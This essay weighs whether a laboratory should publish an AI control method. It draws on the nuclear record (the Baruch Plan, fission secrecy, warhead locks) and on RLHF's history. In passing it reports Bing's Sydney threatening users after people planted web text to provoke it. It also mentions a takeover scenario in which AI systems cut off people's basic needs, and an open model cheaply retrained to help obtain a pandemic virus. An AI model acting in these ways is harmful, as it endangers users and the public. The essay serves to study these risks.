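In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not. Both would have gained from avoiding an arms race, and the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to look for a way to do so. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the negotiations failed.

The most detailed American plan came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting. The committee thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium mines and have a monopoly on all activities with military uses. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would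 have all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs as the last step.

The proposal was made in the sincere belief that it could work, but it had a serious technical weakness. It relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily turn it into a bomb, and denaturing turned out not to prevent this.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, changed the scheme before presenting it in June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later with a rival plan.

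| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | A survey of Soviet atomic resources | A ban, with all atomic bombs destroyed within three months |
| **Punishment** | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| **Security Council veto** | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| **Who runs it** | An international authority for dangerous activities, with private firms doing the mining and refining | Two committees under the Security Council |

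Each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets while the United States gave up little, and the Americans could then walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium and thorium supplies, and that the plan would let the Americans see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the process. The Gromyko Plan reversed the problem by requiring the Americans to disarm almost immediately.

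The quarrel over abolishing the veto had little strategic importance, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other states could threaten war with or without a Security Council vote. Several American critics pointed this out, but Baruch had so oversold the importance of abolishing the veto that he had little room to compromise. He had made something close to a premature commitment.

The two sides also disagreed about who would control the institution. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation predicted that any international authority would really be American. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so the Soviet Union wanted a veto over the authority's actions.

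In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as an effective veto. In his 1949 book *If Russia Strikes*, the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to present the plan as an ultimatum and to attack Soviet atomic facilities with atomic bombs unless Moscow accepted it.

### How much of the failure was due to distrust

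The Baruch Plan did not start the nuclear arms race, because Stalin had fully committed to building a bomb by August 1945, before the Americans had worked out any detailed scheme for international control. He also opposed foreign inspections, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

American support was weak too. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up, so many officials saw little reason to give up their monopoly. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran and news of Soviet spies had damaged relations. By mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and Soviet motives were similar. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have made failure likely and that better policymaking would probably not have saved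 the plan.

Distrust made every step more frightening, but the scheme determined how much trust each step required. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union would end up 2 points better off if the agreement were completed and 3 points worse off if the Americans abandoned it after the survey. It should join only if it thinks the Americans are more than 60% likely to finish. If each side instead made small concessions in turn, so that the Soviet Union would lose only 1 point if the Americans abandoned the agreement, a 34% chance would be enough. Baruch's order of steps therefore required a lot of trust when there was very little.

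No order of steps could have removed the problem entirely. Only the United States had bombs, so it was hard to find concessions of equal value. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have learnt where to attack Soviet facilities.

Contests over the scheme also broke out between people on the same side, and distrust of the Soviet Union cannot fully explain these. When Secretary of State James Byrnes negotiated directly with the Soviet Union in late 1945, Britain and especially France took offence at being left out. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic policy. Groves tried to replace the committee's expert consultants with his own advisers, and the State Department later tried to choose Baruch's advisers for him. Baruch changed the committee's scheme partly because he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for it.

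This is only one case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. It supports only the conclusion that a coordination scheme can start a contest over its own terms, even if the arms race it was meant to prevent has already begun.

### What this means for disclosure

Keeping the American plan for international control of atomic energy secret would not have prevented the disputes over it, although secrecy about the bombs themselves had larger effects. The Acheson-Lilienthal report leaked in March 1946, but the arguments that followed concerned the order in which countries would make concessions and who would control the proposed Atomic Development Authority. A laboratory with a coordination scheme should therefore worry more about who can act on it first than about who hears of it.

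It can make sense to tell a few trusted people about a control method before everyone else. Doing the same with a technique that makes commitments binding would give those people time to lock in their demands. The laboratory should tell all the main parties about such a technique at once, and should not use it to make its own demands before then.

Whoever publishes a technique should also publish a proposed order of steps. A party may gain by committing early to a demand but lose by committing early to a concession, so parties have reason to hurry their demands and delay their concessions. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thought President Truman gave up bargaining power in late 1945 by committing the United States to international control of atomic energy before getting anything in return. A scheme in which matching concessions take effect on the same day would reduce both temptations.

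The parties should settle who will run the institution before it has anything valuable to control. Spreading its facilities among several countries, as Acheson and Lilienthal proposed, would help, because a state is more likely to join if the institution's collapse would not leave its rival with everything. An inventor who insists on running the institution can expect the same suspicion that the Soviet Union felt towards an American-led authority.

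These precautions help only parties that would prefer a fair agreement to victory. Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, and putting the steps in a better order would probably not have changed his mind.

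## What the nuclear record shows

When Baruch presented his plan in 1946, physicists and governments had been arguing for seven years about how much to publish on nuclear energy. Their experience bears on the claims that spreading knowledge can start a race and that sharing a control method can make one less dangerous.

The history of nuclear fission tests the first claim only indirectly. Nobody in 1939 was holding back from building an atomic bomb for fear of losing control of it, and the results that scientists disagreed about publishing helped show how to build a bomb rather than how to control one. But a few scientists did have a missing piece that several rivals could use, and they had to decide whether to publish it.

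### Szilard's proposal

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to look for a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle that strikes one nucleus releases several more particles, which strike other nuclei. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a study of Szilard, says it isn't clear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither.

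Early in 1939, news reached America that neutrons could split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

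On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, and said he might send a cable asking for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and mentioned that he was working on fission, but not that anybody wanted to keep it secret. No cable arrived, and in March the Paris team announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the result. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers.

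On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret would hold but went along. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future work, which left only the French to consent.

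Joliot-Curie's team refused the pact, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team also expected somebody else to break such an unusual agreement, in which case they would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, not from Fermi or Bohr. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so it no longer seemed to be a secret. They also doubted that private copies would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

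The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. But the French refused because they expected to lose by keeping quiet if anybody else published, not simply because they were more optimistic than the others about the effects of publishing. A better-organised proposal might have eased that fear. Szilard thought the Americans should stay silent even without the French, because they could read the French results without revealing their own, and Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them. His colleagues at Columbia thought secrecy was now hopeless, and they published.

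### What the French results set off

On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper prompted official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

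This is good evidence that a publication can start rival programmes, but weaker evidence that silence would have prevented them. Physicists already knew about fission, and Columbia had found the neutrons independently within weeks. But the experiment was difficult, and only the French and Columbia groups were doing it. French silence would probably have delayed the other programmes, though nobody can say by how much.

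Published work also helped Soviet scientists think about a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a paper by Rudolf Peierls on how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had wondered whether to publish it. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used it to work out that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for a secret 1940 memorandum showing the British government that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons.

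News of other countries' work also mattered. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Soviet researchers first learnt of the American and German nuclear programmes from a *New York Times* article in 1940. In February 1941 the Soviet scientist V.A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to pursue atomic energy for military purposes, basing his case on recent research papers, "most of them published abroad" (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Scientists could see from the journals that a bomb might be possible, but that wasn't enough to move the government, which didn't set up a bomb project for another year and a half.

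### A second attempt at secrecy

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Journals in the United States, which was neutral, kept publishing fission research. Szilard pressed a government committee to act, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. In April 1940 an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

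Szilard had already begun, first with his own work and then with other people's. Four results from 1940 show how uneven the secrecy was.

| Date | Result | Published or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| February | Szilard calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work | Withheld |
| Spring | Herbert Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Withheld |
| May | Louis Turner predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium | Withheld |
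| June | Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson produced neptunium, the first step on the way to plutonium | Published |

McMillan and Abelson had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, with no government involvement.

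Breit's plan, much like the one that failed in 1939, protected scientists' claims to their discoveries. But Breit needed the consent of only one country's scientists, and as a well-placed insider he could approach the editors directly. The German army was also overrunning France at the time, which made his case more persuasive.

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. American scientists withheld their measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

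But a more careful German measurement would have revealed the secret. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed a vast industrial effort to build a bomb. The lesson for the laboratory is that withholding a method works best when rivals have reason to believe the method won't work. The laboratory's own rivals, however, are looking for a control method because they believe one exists.

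### What the missing papers revealed

Secrecy also revealed information. During the war, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics. He inferred that the Americans had a secret project, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

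Flerov may have had an earlier clue. In 1940 he and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and no American responded to their report. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, who worked with the Soviet project's leader, as recalling that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Flerov's deduction may have changed little. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter, according to *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Stalin's government also had much better information. In October 1941 a spy in London, almost certainly John Cairncross, passed it the British MAUD Report, which said a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and would take a few years to build.

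Even this report had no immediate effect. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted it. In September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, Stalin finally ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

Flerov inferred from the silence that a project existed, which is the kind of information Bostrom calls an idea hazard, but he learned nothing from it about carbon or plutonium. The censors therefore still protected valuable information, though they might have protected more by letting harmless papers on related subjects continue to appear.

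### The German bomb that never came

Fear of a rival can start a race even when the rival is doing very little. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned the American government that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one first. The German programme turned out to be small. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the German project probably employed about 1,000 people.

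Historians disagree about Heisenberg's reasons. He may have hidden what he knew, made a poor estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need, or never tried very hard to find out. The Americans could see none of this. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (*Newsweek*, quoted in Emery-Xu et al.).

The Manhattan Project has been used as an example of how uncertainty about a rival can push safety aside. Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations and tests. The calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some of the scientists remained worried until after the first test. The project went ahead partly because its scientists didn't know how far Germany had got.

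Einstein's regret is weak evidence that better information would have prevented the bomb. The British report of 1941 also persuaded President Roosevelt to take the idea further, and its argument rested on physics that did not depend on what Germany was doing. The Americans continued the project even after the German threat that had inspired it ended, and carried out the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

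The Americans also had no obvious way to learn the truth in time. Germany had no reason to reveal its weakness in the middle of a war, and nobody would have believed an announcement that it had given up. Laboratories that want to reassure one another therefore need a way to prove how advanced their work is before relations become that bad.

### Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the spies

The Soviet project remained small for most of the war. The Wilson Center's document collection *Pervukhin, Mikhail* includes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, pleaded with Beria for more support. By early 1945 the Soviet project, much like the German one, employed perhaps 1,000 people, and in May its leaders asked for another 400.

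After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, including about 200,000 in Eastern Europe, most of them mining uranium in East Germany.

Moscow had possessed the MAUD Report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, for almost four years when Hiroshima was bombed. That knowledge had led to a modest research project, which became an all-out race after the bombing. Hiroshima was probably not the only cause, since the end of the war in Europe had also freed people and factories. But the record suggests that demonstrating what a technology can do may speed up a race more than describing how it works. This gives the laboratory reason to worry at least as much about a spectacular product launch as about publishing its forty pages.

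A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's account of how it had made the atomic bomb. Scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, and General Groves wanted to set limits on what people who had worked on the bomb could say. He let Smyth describe in broad terms which ways of producing bomb material had worked, but withheld many technical details. Critics said at the time that he had revealed the more important information, since anyone who knew which method to use would discover the details along the way.

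Soviet officials had the book translated, and Kurchatov's team used it to choose between possible approaches. Spies supplied much of the rest. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The description covered implosion, in which explosives placed around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it detonates. Khariton and his colleagues checked everything for themselves because they could not be sure Fuchs was reliable.

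A deletion from the Smyth Report shows how difficult it is to withdraw a published fact. The first edition mentioned that waste products in the Hanford reactors had absorbed so many neutrons that they almost prevented the reactors from running. Officials cut the sentence from the next edition. The Russian translation appeared to follow that later edition but contained the deleted sentence. In 1948 an American physicist concluded that somebody in the Soviet Union had gone through the book very closely. But the British edition had also kept the sentence, so the translators may have come across it without noticing the cut.

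The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after its crash programme began. The Americans had taken about as long, but the Soviet Union had been devastated by the war. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without information from spies, but more slowly. The timetable also depended on uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough, and a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved Kurchatov a year on his first reactor. A shortage of computing power might similarly delay a laboratory's rivals, even if they had its paper.

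Even designs that did not work helped to speed up the race for the hydrogen bomb. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), intelligence from the United States first aroused Soviet interest in such a weapon, and Fuchs's reports on early American designs made the Soviet effort more urgent. Soviet scientists kept trying to make one of those designs work until early 1954, although their first successful hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used a design of their own.

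The Americans knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before that test. But President Truman approved an American hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after its supporters argued that the Soviet Union might be ahead. They pointed out that the Soviet atomic test had come much earlier than expected. Each country hurried because it knew or suspected that the other was trying to build a hydrogen bomb, and the stolen designs brought neither country closer to one.

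### Locks for warheads

The permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon, is a closer parallel to the laboratory's control method. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, which the soldiers guarding it receive only with an order to use the weapon. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, first on weapons stationed in Europe, where it worried that a rebellious officer or an ally might use one without permission.

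The locks help ensure that only authorized people can use a weapon. This addresses part of the control problem, but not the political problem of what those people decide.

An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, and it was willing to share the basic idea with the Soviets during the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats this as a precedent for AI, where the United States may again want to keep its competitors safer to protect itself. RAND also warns that technical help could make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer, and considers risk management procedures and incident reports safer subjects for cooperation.

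The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four cases of nuclear safety and security assistance in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archival documents and interviews. He found that transferring complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation.

With coded locks for nuclear weapons, the most useful help is also the hardest to give to a rival. An official can describe the principle of a coded lock in a speech, but an advanced lock has to fit deep inside a particular warhead, and the engineers who install it rely on experience that no document fully records. To pass on that experience, experts from both countries would have to work together on the details, and each side would risk revealing how its warheads work.

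American laboratories have managed some cooperation of this kind. From 1994 they worked with Russian and Chinese colleagues on safer storage and better monitoring of nuclear materials, and on ways to verify disarmament. The scientists agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and shared procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs. The exchange with Russia lasted until 2005. The exchange with China ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead secrets.

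Relationships like these take years to build. RAND also argues, in discussing the locks, that experts who already know one another can make later cooperation possible. In July 2026 American and Chinese specialists met at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), a non-profit that helped organise the meeting, says that by then strategic competition had derailed the official cooperation and only the experts were still talking.

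Ding's finding is a problem for the view that the laboratory can make its rivals safe by publishing alone. If a competent rival can copy the method from forty pages, the method is more like the basic idea of a lock. If it also depends on the unwritten experience of the laboratory's engineers, publication might convince every rival that control is possible, but most would still be unable to achieve it. The laboratory would then have to send its engineers to help, and a rival might not let them in because they would need to examine its most advanced system.

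### Did the locks lead to more weapons?

If risk compensation occurred, governments with safer weapons would have deployed more of them or kept them in riskier places. There is some reason to think they did. The locks addressed a serious objection to keeping American weapons at allied bases, and the number in Europe grew to about 7,000 by the late 1960s. Without the locks, the United States might have faced more pressure to withdraw some of the weapons.

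But most of the build-up came before the locks could have encouraged it. According to declassified government figures, the American stockpile grew from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to about 25,500 in 1962, when the locks were just coming into use. It peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and then shrank, even as the locks improved. Governments were also willing to do without the locks, since American and British submarines carried nuclear missiles for decades without such locks on the warheads.

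The locks may have made some deployments in Europe easier to defend, but they do not seem to have driven the arms race. They also did not lead either side to build fewer weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads in the early 1960s to roughly 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The locks were meant to prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, and none has ever occurred, although discipline, other safeguards and luck may deserve much of the credit.

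The United States also took a smaller risk by sharing the locks than the laboratory would take by publishing its method. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for more than a decade and was going to keep its weapons with or without American help. Sharing the locks could not create a new competitor, because a country without a bomb had no use for a lock. The precedent therefore supports helping a rival that already has a dangerous system and intends to use it regardless. It gives much less support for helping a rival that has nearly finished its system and is waiting only for a way to control it.

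## What the record of AI alignment research shows

No laboratory has had to decide whether to publish a complete control method for AI, because nobody has one. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* describes some researchers who had become much less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Jan Leike, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, said they were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not yet superhuman. Another researcher expected many current techniques to start failing once models were far beyond human ability.

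The record contains evidence only about partial methods. Researchers still disagree about whether one of them, published in 2017, helped to start the commercial race in AI. Two organisations that worried about such effects tried keeping their research secret.

### Training a model on people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements, suits tasks where people can recognise good work but can't define it precisely. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer could invent a score based on the robot's sensors, but the robot might learn to score highly without doing what anybody wanted. The researchers hoped that a better way to communicate goals would ease worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's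 values.

They replaced the programmer's score with a second program, the reward model, which learns what people like. Training repeats three steps:

1. The system attempts its task, and a person watches pairs of one- or two-second clips and picks the better clip in each pair.
2. The reward model adjusts its scores to predict those choices.
3. The system changes its behaviour to earn higher scores from the reward model.

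If the reward model gives two clips total scores of *A* and *B*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(*A*) ÷ (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Because people make mistakes, the researchers assumed that 10% of choices were random, which lowers the 95% to about 91%.

Each comparison took people only a few seconds. The method learnt most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the experiment with fifteen minutes to five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to define with a formula.

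Christiano and colleagues built on an existing idea, citing work from 2012 and 2014 that took the same approach to much simpler problems. Their contribution was to reduce the amount of human feedback needed, which made the approach practical for large modern systems.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wanted to use RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. A trial with language models in 2017 was disappointing. A larger OpenAI team completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and OpenAI later began applying the method to its products.

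*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

RLHF therefore not only helped prevent bad behaviour but also made a small model more pleasing to users than one over a hundred times its size, so the "safety tax" was negative for this purpose. Such a method appeals to careful and careless companies alike, and it could help a company that has fallen behind and can't afford the largest models.

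OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in a discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Microsoft and Google were soon competing to add chatbots to their search engines.

The commercial race began more than five years after the 2017 paper, and publication alone did not start it. OpenAI, which had helped to invent the method, was the first to have a huge success with it. Rivals could read the paper, but they also needed a capable language model, people to judge its answers and engineers to make the parts work together. The British report on the atomic bomb had a similarly modest effect in Moscow before Hiroshima.

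RLHF may also have made companies more willing to release chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Companies that feared a similar scandal had a reason to keep their chatbots private, and RLHF weakened that reason. The laboratory with the forty-page method worries about a larger version of this process, although these companies feared embarrassment rather than catastrophe.

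### Did RLHF start the race?

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. He added that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same parts, and that researchers can learn from working systems which failures occur in practice.

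Christiano accepted that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, but thought it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He also thought that slowing AI by withholding RLHF would bring little benefit, because people would underestimate AI for longer, then spend heavily once they noticed, making progress more sudden. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous.

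He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 might have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano found the $10 billion figure implausible until Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023. An increase of 2–5% seemed reasonable to Christiano, which resolved much of their disagreement about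 the figure.

They still differed on other points:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| **Why ChatGPT succeeded** | It was easy to use, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become | Mostly RLHF |
| **Whether others would have used RLHF** | Yes, unless something simpler worked as well | Far from certain |
| **How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT's release** | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

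The last row concerns ChatGPT as a whole. To estimate the effect of RLHF, one has to multiply by its share of the credit, and then by the chance that nobody else would have had something equally good at the same time. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, which leaves 4–8 weeks. If there was an even chance that somebody else would have been ready, the expected effect falls to 2–4 weeks. On Christiano's side, suppose RLHF deserves a tenth of the credit. His 1–4 weeks then become roughly one to three days, even before any allowance for what others would have done. (The even chance and the tenth are invented for illustration.)

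The estimate of a few weeks does not account for who had joined the race, which also worried Habryka. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading AI laboratories, which had been fairly independent until then. He also thought regulation would be harder to pass once both companies had committed themselves to AI. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding competitors can do more harm than revealing everybody's capabilities.

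Another commenter thought the shock might help regulation, because sudden advances could alarm the public and very large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### What would have happened anyway

One way to measure the effect of RLHF is to compare models trained with and without it. OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3.5 that seemed to allow this comparison, text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, and text-davinci-002, trained with simpler methods. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One reader, who had been unimpressed by dialogues with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT far better on the day it came out.

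According to commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI trained the older model to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. Both models therefore learnt from human feedback, and comparing them can show only whether the reward model and reinforcement learning added much. OpenAI may also have changed the data or made other improvements to the newer model, which would affect the comparison.

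Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was better evidence. In early 2023 the chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened and insulted some of its users. Habryka considered it commercially unviable and believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If he was right, it would show that the simpler techniques were no substitute for RLHF. But his belief about the training was based on another writer's guess. Sydney's problems may also have had other causes, since it could search the web and users planted text online to provoke it.

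His other argument was that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his case because rivals had longer to act. However, Google's sister company DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Sparrow was only partly independent of OpenAI's work, since DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper and hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models.

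This evidence makes it hard to believe that RLHF would have remained unused for long, but it doesn't show that somebody else would have made it work by November 2022. Christiano says that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on costly human judgements was impractical.

One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they would not have, he was responsible for the harm. Christiano replied that doing something earlier, or in a different way, can still matter. His reply is sound, but it applies to harms as well as benefits, so a laboratory that excuses publishing a method because rivals would soon have found it can't also take credit for years of added safety.

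RLHF also leaves much of the control problem unsolved. A reward model learns what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that only look right. RLHF's effects on competition may therefore be a poor guide to how a method that worked on superhuman systems would affect it. Such a method could be worth far more to a company or an army, so the rush to use it could be greater.

### Nielsen's case against alignment as a goal

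In 2025 the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give people, whether or not anyone loses control of it. A superintelligence would speed up science, which might lead to a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Alignment research makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, which brings such discoveries closer.

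Ruthenis feared that a successful control method would let one person rule forever. Nielsen worried more that many people would have access to weapons that nobody could defend against. He doubted that well-behaved models would prevent this, because other developers could use the same techniques to build models without such restraint. In one experiment, researchers spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model, which made it far more helpful to somebody trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

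Nielsen calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety". Companies already pay for it because customers dislike rude or disobedient products, just as airlines pay to prevent crashes. They have less reason to pay for protection against harms that appear slowly or fall on other people. He therefore advises researchers to work on governance, defences against dangerous technologies, or a slowdown. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong.

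He does not want uncontrolled superintelligence. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which an Olympic team would require but which can distract a swimmer who thinks of nothing else.

Nielsen's argument contains some tension. If companies will always buy enough alignment research, one more researcher adds little safety but also does little to speed up AI. The harm would come mainly from people who work on a method before companies want it, as Christiano did in 2017. His objection would then apply most strongly to early, original research, which is also where a researcher can contribute most to safety.

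Readers who discussed the essay raised other objections:

- **An aligned system could help to prevent dangerous discoveries.** Developers might train it not to create technologies faster than institutions can cope with them. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, so a superintelligence might recognise such dangers early.
- **AI could defeat humanity without a new weapon.** If AI systems ran most robots and infrastructure, they could jointly cut off people's basic needs. Only alignment would prevent this.
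- **Other defences may only buy time.** One reader thought that a fully aligned superintelligence could offer lasting protection, but also that it would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would naturally resist.

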